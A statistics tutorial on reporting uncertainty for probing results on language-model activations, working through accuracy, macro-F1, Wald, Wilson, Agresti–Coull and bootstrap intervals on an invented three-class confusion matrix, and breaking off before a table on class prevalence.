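# Reporting uncertainty for probing results: bootstrap intervals, seed variance and point-estimate tables

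## What a probing result measures, and what a point estimate leaves out

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's activations carry. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output. A language model computes a long list of them for each word or word piece at every layer, which is one of the successive stages of its computation. To test whether a layer carries a property such as a word's part of speech or a statement's truth, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from that layer's activations alone. The network under study, called the base model, stays fixed. If the probe predicts well on examples that were not in its training data, the property is decodable from that layer.

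Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* traces probing to 2015 work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probe" for classifiers applied to a network's intermediate layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists probing among the most widely used ways of analysing such networks.

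Papers usually report probing results in a table with one number for each model and layer. Each number is a point estimate, a single value with no indication of how far off it could be. A different sample of test examples or another training run would have given a different number.

In a typical probing study, the researcher labels hundreds or thousands of inputs with the property of interest, runs each through the base model, and saves the activations at a chosen layer, often those at the last token. The researcher then trains a probe on part of the labelled set and scores it on the rest. The simplest probe is linear and computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are learned parameters, and g turns the raw outputs into class probabilities. The score fills one cell of the results table, and the researcher repeats the process for each layer to fill the other cells.

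*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent the correctness of their answers, followed this pattern for eleven models with 640 to 1,280 samples per dataset. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) used about 1,000 labelled responses from each of seven question-answering benchmarks and held out 20% of them, about 200, for testing. The researchers repeated the experiments with five seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) for two figures and used one seed everywhere else.

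### From a confusion matrix to one number

Suppose a probe sorts inputs into three classes, A, B and C, and a researcher tests it on 1,000 held-out examples. A confusion matrix records the full outcome, with the true classes as rows and the probe's predictions as columns.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True A | 760 | 35 | 5 | 800 |
| True B | 40 | 125 | 5 | 170 |
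| True C | 8 | 4 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 808 | 164 | 28 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of examples on the diagonal: (760 + 125 + 18) / 1,000 = 0.903. Whether that is good depends on what it is compared with. Belinkov asks the same question about a hypothetical score of 87.8. Here, a probe that always answered A would score 0.800, because 80% of the examples are A (the prevalence of A).

Three further measures look at one class at a time.

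- precision = correct predictions of the class / all predictions of the class
- recall = correct predictions of the class / all true members of the class
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2 × correct / (predicted + true)

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 760/808 = 0.941 | 760/800 = 0.950 | 1,520/1,608 = 0.945 |
| B | 125/164 = 0.762 | 125/170 = 0.735 | 250/334 = 0.749 |
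| C | 18/28 = 0.643 | 18/30 = 0.600 | 36/58 = 0.621 |

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the class F1 scores, (0.94527 + 0.74850 + 0.62069) / 3 = 0.77149, or 0.771. (Averaging the rounded scores gives 0.772, so it is better to round last.) A probe that always answers A gets a macro-F1 of only 0.296, since its F1 is 0.889 on A and zero on the other two classes. Researchers with unbalanced data often choose macro-F1 because it gives such a probe a low score. But class C has only 30 examples and its F1 counts for a third of the average, so a few of those examples can change macro-F1 considerably.

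Recomputing a published figure can give the wrong result if the paper's matrix layout or macro-F1 formula differs from the one above. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts predictions in the rows and true classes in the columns, the reverse of the matrix above, and reading it the wrong way round swaps precision and recall. Some researchers compute macro-F1 by averaging the class F1 scores, as above, while others average precision and recall over the classes first and then combine the two averages.

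In the invented example, the two formulas give nearly the same macro F1, 0.7715 and 0.7717, because precision and recall are close within each class. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the gap can approach 0.5. In one of their cases, a classifier gets all 100 members of one class right but only 100 of the 10,100 members of the other. Averaging the class F1 scores gives 0.020, while computing F1 from the averaged precision and recall gives 0.505. Opitz and Burst recommend that researchers average the class scores, or at least state which formula they used.

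### What could have come out differently

Belinkov writes a probing score as a function of four things: the probe, the labelled dataset for the probe, the base model, and the data that trained the base model. Each score in a table is the value of that function for one setting of all four. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats a measured score as one draw of a random variable. For a probe, at least five things could have turned out differently. Which of them matter depends on the target quantity, the unknown value that the score is meant to estimate.

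| What could have differed | What a repeat would look like | Narrowest claim it can upset |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples | Score the same probe on 1,000 new inputs | This trained probe on new inputs |
| Training examples and split | Train again on other labelled examples | This training recipe |
| The probe's seed | Same data, new initial weights and data order | This training recipe |
| Layer or seed chosen for the table | Run the whole search again and choose again | This training recipe, with its search |
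| The base model's own training run | Train the base model again from scratch | Models trained this way |

Broader claims are subject to the uncertainty of narrower ones. Claiming that models trained in a certain way encode a property requires accounting for every source of uncertainty in the table. If the claim is only that this particular probe is about 90% accurate on inputs like these, the uncertainty comes only from the choice of test examples, provided those examples weren't used to train or choose the probe.

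Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to a particular training set from the average error of the same fitting procedure over many training sets. They write that the first matters most to a practitioner who deploys a specific model, and the second to a researcher who compares procedures. In probing, the practitioner might use a probe to flag suspicious activity in a language model. The researcher more often wants to make a claim about a layer and uses the individual probe only as an instrument for that.

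A paper would report the invented probe as a single row listing one base model, one layer, an accuracy of 0.903 and a macro-F1 of 0.771. The row is decent evidence that this probe labels about nine in ten new inputs correctly, if they come from the same source in the same proportions. It is much weaker evidence that training another probe on this layer would again give about 0.90, because it records a single training run on a single training set. It provides no information about a second copy of the base model trained from a different seed. A high score also does not establish that the base model itself uses the property.

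Bouthillier and colleagues repeated training on five tasks, 200 times for each source of randomness, holding the others fixed. Resampling the data changed the score most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and the hyperparameter search produced about as much as the initial weights. They warn that the contributions are not independent, so they do not add up to the total variance. The models were for image, text and protein-binding tasks and mostly far larger than a probe, so the proportions may not carry over to probes.

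For some probes the seed has no effect. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and a solver run to convergence will find it from any starting point. A probe that learns in small random steps and stops early, as those in *From Signals to Transfer* did, can reach a slightly different solution each time. Seeds can also control things other than the probe's training. In *The Confidence Manifold* they set the train/test splits, the assignment of questions to folds and the sampling of generated text, so the reported spread combines several rows of the table. That spread was under 0.02 for ten of the eleven models on the main measure, but about 0.20 for two models when a probe trained on one dataset was tested on another.

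Choosing the layer is a separate problem, because the choice favours scores that came out high by luck. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies whether activations show that a model's attempt at a problem will pass or fail, states that it reports the maximum across layers and chose the layer on those same scores, with no further held-out data. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports test accuracy at the layer that did best on separate validation data, along with the average over all layers, each as a mean with a standard deviation over five seeds.

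The base model's training takes the most compute to repeat. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data order, because a conclusion drawn from one released model may not hold for the training procedure in general. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) uses ten such runs of a newer model. Hardly any probing study has the compute for this, so most should limit their claims to the models they probed.

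### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. Standard error measures how much an estimate, such as that mean, would typically vary from one sample to the next. For the mean of n independent values, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. As n grows, the standard error shrinks, while the standard deviation approaches a fixed value. Habibzadeh (2025) makes the same distinction in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, describing the standard deviation as a measure of the data's dispersion and the standard error as a measure of the mean's precision.

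*Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, a tutorial, ranks confusing the standard deviation with the standard error among the most frequent data-entry errors in such reviews. Its example has six values, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so the standard error is 1.2/√6, or about 0.5. Readers may make the same mistake with a probing table that doesn't say which of the two follows the "±". If five independent training runs average 90.3% with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of that average is 0.45 points, so mistaking one for the other gives an error of more than a factor of two.

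Accuracy is a mean, so the formula applies to it directly. The invented probe's 0.903, for example, is the average of 903 ones and 97 zeros. Macro-F1 is not an average over examples, so researchers usually estimate its standard error with the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many samples drawn with replacement from the test set.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The textbook 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. The 95% refers to the procedure rather than to any one interval. If someone repeatedly computes 95% intervals in valid applications, on average 95% of them will contain the true value (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). This long-run share is called the coverage.

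A 95% confidence level is the rate at which a procedure's intervals cover the true value over repeated samples. It is often misread as the chance that the true value lies inside the one interval reported. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the error with a deliberately silly procedure that uses two observations of some quantity. If the first is larger, the interval contains every number, and otherwise it is empty. The procedure covers the true value half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure, but anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the true value.

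Misreadings of confidence intervals are very common. A review by Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, describes a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference.

Reading a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value makes little numerical difference for a probe with accuracy near 0.9 on 1,000 independent examples. A Bayesian calculation, which does yield a probability for the true value, gives almost the same interval if it starts with no preference among possible accuracies. The error is larger when researchers expect 95% of repeat results to fall inside the first interval, as Lytsy and colleagues note many do. The figure is about 83%,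 because the repeat has its own error. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error √2 times that of one estimate, so 1.96 standard errors of one estimate equal only 1.39 standard errors of the difference.

Confidence intervals can also miss the true value more often than stated when their assumptions fail. Bates and colleagues simulated a classifier trained on 90 examples with 1,000 features each, proportions common in probing, and scored it by cross-validation, which uses every example in turn for training and testing. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, because reusing the examples correlates the errors in different folds and the usual formula does not account for that correlation. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss only 10% of the time.

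A sound interval can also cover fewer sources of uncertainty than the reader assumes. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the activations of tool-calling language models, the researchers trained a probe at every layer and computed an interval for each from 10,000 bootstrap resamples, with the probes' predictions held fixed. They resampled families of test scenarios, so the intervals account for the choice of scenarios but not for retraining or the search for the best layer. The researchers caution that even narrow intervals give limited evidence about how reliable the selected layer is.

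*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses 95% intervals for every error bar in one figure, but the bars represent two kinds of uncertainty. For the probes, the team trained 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, so the bar shows how the result might have differed with another 100 seeds. For the language models, they ran one evaluation without random sampling, so the bar shows the uncertainty from using a finite test set.

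## Intervals for accuracy from a finite test set

Uncertainty from the finite test set is the easiest kind to measure, because it requires no retraining and no further use of the base model. Suppose the trained probe is fixed and the 1,000 test examples are independent draws from the inputs of interest. The quantity to estimate is then this probe's accuracy on all such inputs, and the observed 0.903 differs from it only because of which examples were drawn.

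Write p for the unknown accuracy. Each test example scores 1 or 0, and the mean of such a score is p. Because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the mean of the squared score is also p. Variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so each score has variance p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add, so the number correct out of n has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get an accuracy divides its variance by n², which gives

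standard error of accuracy = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Since p is unknown, the usual practice is to substitute the observed accuracy. For the invented probe, the standard error is then √(0.903 × 0.097 / 1,000) = 0.0094. The formula fails when examples are correlated, as tokens from the same sentence are, and the true standard error is then usually larger.

### The Wald and Wilson intervals

For a proportion, statisticians call the textbook interval the Wald interval. With p̂ for the observed accuracy, it is

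p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

For the running example it is 0.903 ± 0.018, or 0.885 to 0.921.

The Wald interval is unreliable because its standard error uses p̂ in place of p. When the score is already above one half, a lucky test sample raises the score and shrinks the standard error, so the interval is narrowest when it is most likely to be wrong. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the nominal 95% Wald interval and found that it can change sharply with a tiny change in the true proportion. With 100 examples, coverage is 0.952 if the true proportion is 0.106 and 0.911 if it is 0.107. The formula treats successes and errors alike, so a probe with a true accuracy of 0.894 or 0.893 has the same coverage, respectively.

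A larger test set does not always improve the coverage of the Wald interval. For a probe that is wrong on 0.5% of inputs, coverage climbs to 0.945 at 591 test examples and then drops to 0.792 at 592, according to Brown and colleagues. When the probe makes exactly one error in n examples, the upper end of the interval for its error rate is about 2.958/n. This is 0.005006 at n = 591, just above the true rate of 0.005, and 0.004997 at n = 592, just below it. About 15% of test sets of this size contain exactly one error, and at n = 592 their intervals all miss the true rate.

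Textbooks usually describe the Wald interval as safe if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues proved that this rule fails even for very large n. Coverage can still fall to 0.875 or lower under the "at least 5" version, and to 0.926 or lower under the "at least 10" version.

The Wilson interval avoids the substitution. It takes each candidate value of p in turn, computes the standard error that this candidate implies, and keeps the candidate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

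|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

( np̂ + z²/2 ± z √( np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) ) / ( n + z² ).

With 903 correct out of 1,000, the centre is 904.92/1,003.84 = 0.9015 and the half-width is 0.0184, so the interval runs from 0.883 to 0.920. It extends 0.020 below the observed score and 0.017 above it. This asymmetry is appropriate because scores vary more for a probe with a true accuracy of 0.883 than for one with a true accuracy of 0.920.

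The centre of the Wilson interval is the accuracy the probe would have if the test set had z² = 3.84 extra examples, half of them right and half wrong, as Kahouadji (2025) shows in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*. Agresti and Coull simplified this by adding two correct and two incorrect examples, then computing the Wald interval. For the running example, the result matches Wilson's to three decimals. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but is wider.

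Kahouadji simulated the Wald, Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals for every sample size up to 1,000 and every true proportion from 0.01 to 0.99, and counted the combinations in which coverage reached 95%. For samples of up to 100, the share was 14% for Wald, 61% for Wilson and 75% for Agresti–Coull. For all samples up to 1,000, it was 62%, 80% and 84%. This criterion is strict for all three methods, because with 1,000 simulated samples per combination, a method whose true coverage is exactly 95% would miss the threshold about half the time from simulation noise alone. Wider intervals also meet it more easily, so the results are stronger evidence against Wald than for choosing Agresti–Coull over Wilson.

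Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or the similar Bayesian Jeffreys interval, for test sets of 40 examples or fewer, and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones because it is simpler.

These intervals can show whether a difference between test sets needs explaining. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of a set of 100 school mathematics problems and found it noteworthy that models' accuracy varied between versions. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalyses their results. One model scored 74% on the original problems and between about 69% and 81% on the new versions. The Wilson interval for 74 out of 100 runs from 65% to 82%, so sampling alone could have produced the whole spread.

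### The same formula for one class

Recall for class C is also a proportion, 18 of 30, so its n is 30. The Wald interval for this recall of 0.60 is 0.42 to 0.78, and the Wilson interval is 0.42 to 0.75. The Wilson interval is 33 points wide, while the accuracy interval from the same test set was less than four points wide. A reader of the table can't rule out that the probe misses more than half of class C.

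For precision, n is instead the number of examples that the probe labelled C. Of those 28 examples, 18 were correct, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.46 to 0.79. Recall for class A, which has 800 members, is 0.950, with an interval of 0.933 to 0.963. A paper that reports per-class scores should print the class counts, because the total size of the test set is a poor guide to the uncertainty for a rare class.

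None of these formulas applies to F1 or macro-F1, so researchers bootstrap those metrics. Accuracy does not need the bootstrap, but it is the easiest metric for showing how the method works and where it fails.

### The bootstrap

The basic procedure takes a few lines of code:

1. Run the trained probe once on all n test examples and store the true label and the predicted label of each.
2. Draw n of these stored pairs at random with replacement. Some pairs will come up several times and about 37% will not come up at all.
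3. Compute the score on the pairs drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times and keep the B scores.
5. Sort them. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% percentile interval, and the standard deviation of the B scores is the bootstrap standard error.

The bootstrap resamples only the stored predictions. The probe's weights, training set, layer and base model stay fixed, so the interval reflects only the variation from sampling the test set, as did the intervals in *PRISM*. Resampling stored predictions also takes only seconds on a laptop, so compute is no reason to omit the interval.

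Each true label has to be resampled together with its prediction. The *bootstrap* function in the Python library SciPy resamples each input array separately by default, so the user has to set the "paired" option to keep matching elements together. Without it, the invented probe's resampled accuracies would centre on about 0.675, the rate at which shuffled labels and predictions agree. That is far enough from 0.903 to be easy to notice, but the error might be harder to spot with a balanced dataset and a weak probe.

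Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 bootstrap resamples (B) for routine use. Older advice from Efron, who invented the method, was about 200 for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval. Hesterberg argues that two people analysing the same data should not get noticeably different answers because their random draws differed. He wants 95% certainty that the tail beyond each end of the interval holds between 2.25% and 2.75% of the bootstrap distribution, which requires 1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / B) ≤ 0.0025, or B of about 15,000. Raising B further reduces simulation noise but adds no information about the probe, which only more test examples can provide.

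For accuracy, the bootstrap interval can be computed without simulation. Each draw picks a correct prediction with probability 0.903, so the number correct in a resample is binomial with p = 0.903. The bootstrap standard error is exactly the 0.0094 computed earlier, and the percentile interval is 0.884 to 0.921. Like the Wald interval, the basic bootstrap substitutes the observed accuracy for the true accuracy, so we should expect it to fail in the same cases.

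Percentile intervals are also too narrow in small samples, which Hesterberg traces to two causes. Resamples vary around their own mean slightly less than fresh samples would, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). The percentile method also ignores error in the estimated spread, which the classical t interval handles with a larger multiplier. Together, these make the percentile interval for a mean about 18% narrower than the t interval with 10 observations, and 0.2% narrower with 1,000.

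### Two repairs: BCa and pseudo-counts

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, uses the same B scores but reads off different percentiles. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, give the rule. In place of the percentile α (0.025 or 0.975 for a 95% interval), BCa uses

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z_α) / (1 − a(z₀ + z_α)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_α is the normal value for α, −1.96 or 1.96. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of bootstrap scores that fall below the observed score. If exactly half do, z₀ is zero. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes, and software usually estimates it by leaving out one example at a time. With both at zero, the formula returns α and BCa is the ordinary percentile interval.

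DiCiccio and Efron illustrate the effect with the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix estimated from 20 patients. Of 2,000 bootstrap values, 1,179 fell below the observed one, so z₀ was 0.226, and the acceleration a was 0.105. For a 90% interval, BCa therefore used the 15.7th and 99.5th percentiles instead of the plain method's 5th and 95th. The correction is much smaller for the invented probe. Its acceleration is about −0.014, and if half of the resamples that tie with the observed accuracy are counted as below it, BCa uses roughly the 2nd and 97th percentiles. The interval becomes 0.883 to 0.920, the same as Wilson's.

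In theory, the coverage error of a one-sided BCa limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n for large samples, compared with 1/√n for the standard interval. DiCiccio and Efron note that the advantage in small samples has been less striking when the bootstrap draws from the raw data without assuming a distribution, which is how researchers use it on a probe's predictions.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes a simpler fix that applies the Agresti–Coull idea to the bootstrap. The method adds one correct and one incorrect pseudo-observation to the stored results, draws n + 2 results with replacement each time, and takes percentiles as before. For the running example, it resamples from 904 correct results out of 1,002, which again gives 0.883 to 0.920. The two extra results barely affect the interval with 1,000 examples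 but affect it a lot with 20. Anglin extends the method to F1 by adding one pseudo-observation to each cell of the two-class confusion matrix.

The table compares five of these methods on the running example, on class C, and on a case where a probe finds all 30 members of a class.

| Method | 903 of 1,000 | 18 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.885–0.921 | 0.425–0.775 | 1.000–1.000 |
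| Percentile bootstrap | 0.884–0.921 | 0.433–0.767 | 1.000–1.000 |
| Wilson | 0.883–0.920 | 0.423–0.754 | 0.886–1.000 |
| Agresti–Coull (cut off at 1) | 0.883–0.920 | 0.423–0.754 | 0.862–1.000 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.883–0.921 | 0.406–0.773 | 0.884–1.000 |

### Perfect and near-perfect scores

In the last column, the Wald and bootstrap intervals have zero width even though the test set has only 30 examples. The Wald formula multiplies by 1 − p̂, which is zero. The bootstrap draws only from correct predictions, so every resample scores 1.000. Neither interval reflects the uncertainty about the probe's true accuracy. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.95 would get all 30 right about 21% of the time, and one with 0.90 about 4% of the time.

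BCa, SciPy's default method, doesn't help here. When all the resampled scores are identical, the function can return "not a number" for the ends of the interval, along with a warning. Anglin's pseudo-counts give an interval of 0.906 to 1.000, because some resamples now include the added error. For a perfect score, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), which is 0.886 for 30 examples and 0.996 for 1,000.

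When a probe makes only one error, the bootstrap interval has some width but is still too narrow. If the probe gets 29 of 30 right, the percentile interval is 0.900 to 1.000 and the Wilson interval is 0.833 to 0.994. The bootstrap interval is too high at both ends, and it includes 1.000, which the observed error rules out.

The Wald interval also has zero width when the score is zero. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing a language model's activations would correct its failures to detect medical emergencies. One method corrected 0 of 79. They reported a Wilson interval of 0 to 4.6%. A Wald interval would have been 0 to 0, wrongly implying that the experiment had shown the method never works.

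In the same study, Basu and colleagues matched the interval to the score. They used Wilson intervals for proportions, BCa intervals for a correlation-type score, and an ordinary bootstrap for their probes' AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.982 on 400 cases, with an interval of 0.968 to 0.993, but this interval does not account for choosing the best of 28 layers.

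The bootstrap interval for AUROC can also collapse to a single point. If every positive case in the test set ranks above every negative one, the same is true in any resample that contains both kinds, so the interval is 1.000 to 1.000. Wilson's formula does not apply to AUROC, so in that case a paper should at least report the number of positives and negatives in the test set.

### How often the intervals are right

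Anglin ran simulations to measure the coverage of these methods for proportions such as recall, precision and accuracy. She drew samples of 10 to 250 independent results with true proportions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and built each type of interval from them, using 2,000 resamples for the bootstrap ones.

The Wald and percentile bootstrap intervals did worst, especially when samples were small and scores were high. With 20 results and a true proportion of 0.95, each contained the true value in about 66% of samples. With 10 results, coverage fell to 40.1% for Wald and 38.1% for the percentile bootstrap. Perfect scores account for nearly all of this. A probe with a true recall of 0.95 gets 10 out of 10 with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, and each of those samples yields an interval from 1 to 1, which excludes 0.95, so coverage cannot exceed 0.401. Even at proportions of 0.5 to 0.7,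 where perfect scores are rare, Wald coverage was often around 0.925 for samples under 50.

Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson all fixed the problem. Wilson's lowest coverage was 0.89, at 11 results and a true proportion of 0.95, while Agresti–Coull's never fell below 0.925. BCa was better than the percentile interval, but its coverage was still too low with fewer than about 50 results at a true proportion of 0.9, and fewer than about 75 at 0.95. The bootstrap with one pseudo-success and one pseudo-failure had adequate coverage across the whole grid. Adding two of each overcorrected, and the upper end of the interval sometimes fell below the true value.

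Anglin recommends Agresti–Coull for proportions and the pseudo-count bootstrap where no interval formula exists. The evidence for the pseudo-count method is a single set of simulations that stops at 0.95, and many probes score higher. For plain accuracy, there is little reason to prefer it to Wilson or Agresti–Coull, which have been studied for decades.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues more broadly against normal approximations in small evaluations. The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent values are approximately normal. The paper's simulations drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each generated 200 datasets at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. The nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 examples, and less often at smaller sizes.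 Bootstrap intervals also fell short, even with 10,000 resamples. The Wilson interval did well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts with every accuracy equally likely and takes its ends from a Beta(1 + correct, 1 + incorrect) distribution. For the running example, the Bayesian interval is also 0.883 to 0.920.

The Bayesian result comes partly from the simulation's design, which draws true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes. This makes the interval's average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true accuracies from other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation. Wilson's good result does not depend on this match. The 92.5% is also an average over all accuracies, so it does not show coverage near 1, where Anglin found the worst failures and where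 many probes score.

They concede that the normal approximation works well with thousands of examples. They deliberately give no exact threshold, because the size at which it becomes safe depends on the problem, and the better methods are as easy to use. Both points apply to probes. For 903 correct out of 1,000, the Wald and Wilson intervals differ by less than 0.002 at either end and no conclusion could turn on that. For a test set of 200, the size in *From Signals to Transfer*, a probe with 190 correct has a Wald interval of 0.920 to 0.980 and a Wilson interval of 0.910 to 0.973. That is a shift of nearly a point at the lower end, which is as large as many differences between layers. (Whether two probes differ is a separate question, and comparing their intervals by eye is a poor way to answer it.)

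### How many test examples a given width needs

A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. Anglin computed how many results a researcher needs for a 95% interval that extends no more than a chosen distance on each side. These are her figures for the Agresti–Coull method.

| True proportion | ±0.025 | ±0.05 | ±0.075 | ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,288 | 320 | 140 | 78 |
| 0.75 | 1,149 | 285 | 126 | 70 |
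| 0.80 | 983 | 245 | 108 | 61 |
| 0.85 | 786 | 199 | 89 | 51 |
| 0.90 | 562 | 145 | 69 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 314 | 93 | 48 | 31 |

The pseudo-count bootstrap needs slightly fewer results, for example 547 instead of 562 for an interval of ±0.025 at a proportion of 0.90. Halving the width takes about four times as many results, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. A given width takes fewer results at high scores than at middling ones, so a researcher who plans for 0.95 and gets 0.80 will end up with a wider interval than intended.

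These sample sizes count only the results that enter the score, which for recall are those for members of the class. Estimating a recall of about 0.70 for class C to within 0.10 takes 78 members of C. At a prevalence of 3%, that requires a test set of about 2,600, or about 10,700 to get within 0.05. The 1,000 examples in the running example are plenty for accuracy but far too few for the recall of class C. If labels are expensive, it is cheaper to collect extra examples of C and use them only for its recall, which does not depend on how common the class is. Accuracy and precision do depend on the class mix, so the researcher should compute them on the original mix.

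## Why macro-F1 depends on a few examples of the rare classes

In the running example, the 30 members of class C have 3% of the weight in accuracy, but the F1 of their class has a third of the weight in macro-F1. If the probe had correctly labelled three more of them that it mislabelled as A, accuracy would rise from 0.903 to 0.906, the F1 of class C from 0.621 to 0.689, and macro-F1 from 0.771 to 0.795. If the probe had instead correctly labelled three more As that it mislabelled as B, accuracy would also rise to 0.906, but macro-F1 would rise only to 0.774.

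The gain of more than two points here comes from three examples, but a researcher comparing two layers could easily read it as a real difference.

### How much each example moves the score

The standard error of macro-F1 has a longer formula than the standard error of accuracy, but it follows from the same idea once each example is assigned a number. For a given class, let t be the share of test examples that belong to the class and are labeled correctly by the probe. Let s be the share that belong to the class plus the share that the probe assigns to it. Then F1 = 2t/s. For class C, t is 0.018 and s is 0.030 + 0.028 = 0.058.

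An example's influence is the rate at which the score changes as that example gets slightly more weight in the test set. Differentiating 2t/s gives the influence of one example on the F1 of one class:

(2c − m × F1) / s.

Here c is 1 if the example is a correctly labelled member of the class and 0 otherwise, and m is how many of the example's two labels, true and predicted, are that class (0, 1 or 2). The example's influence on macro-F1 is the average of its influences on the three class F1 scores. For instance, a correctly labelled C has an influence of (2 − 2 × 0.6207)/0.058 = 13.08 on the F1 of class C and none on the other two, so its influence on macro-F1 is 13.08/3 = 4.36.

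| Outcome | Examples | Influence on macro-F1 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled A | 760 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |
| B labelled B | 125 | 0.50 | 4.0% |
| C labelled C | 18 | 4.36 | 43.2% |
| A and B confused | 75 | −0.94 | 8.4% |
| A and C confused | 13 | −3.76 | 23.2% |
| B and C confused | 9 | −4.31 | 21.1% |

The influences average zero over the test set. In large samples, macro-F1 varies as much as their average does, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, or 0.890/√1,000 = 0.028. This is three times the standard error of accuracy, and the 95% interval runs from 0.716 to 0.827. About 88% of the variance comes from the 40 of the 1,000 examples that belong to class C or that the probe labelled C.

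Statisticians call this calculation the delta method. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) used it in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* to derive a closed formula for the variance of macro-F1, and published R code for it. For their worked example, which has 100 cases in three classes and a macro-F1 of 0.689, their formula and the influence calculation above both give a standard error of 0.065. Yuan and Jiang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining*, apply the per-example version to any measure that depends only on a two-class confusion matrix, which makes resampling unnecessary.

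For the F1 of a single class, the formula is simpler. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, call an example relevant if it truly belongs to the class or the classifier assigned it to the class. With ν relevant examples, the variance of F1 is approximately

F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1)² / (2ν).

Examples that neither belong to a class nor receive its label have no effect on the class's F1, however many there are. Lam and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that searched forum posts for suggestions. Only 131 of the 833 test posts were relevant, and the F1 of 0.740 had an interval about 13 points wide. The interval for accuracy on the same posts would be about three points wide.

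Their preferred intervals adapt Wilson's method, and one is easy to compute by hand. You compute the Wilson interval for the share of relevant examples the classifier got right, then convert each endpoint q to 2q/(1 + q). The share is 18 of 40 for class C. The table shows the results for all three classes.

| Class | True members | Relevant examples | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 848 | 0.945 | 0.933–0.956 |
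| B | 170 | 209 | 0.749 | 0.693–0.797 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 0.621 | 0.470–0.751 |

### Prevalence changes the score itself

So far, the class mix has been fixed, and the noise has come from having few examples of C. Changing the mix also changes the macro-F1 that an unlimited test set would give, because precision depends on how common each class is.

Suppose the probe's error rates within each class stay the same, so it still labels 60% of Cs correctly and still mislabels the same small fractions of As and Bs as C. The next table shows what happens when only the class proportions change.

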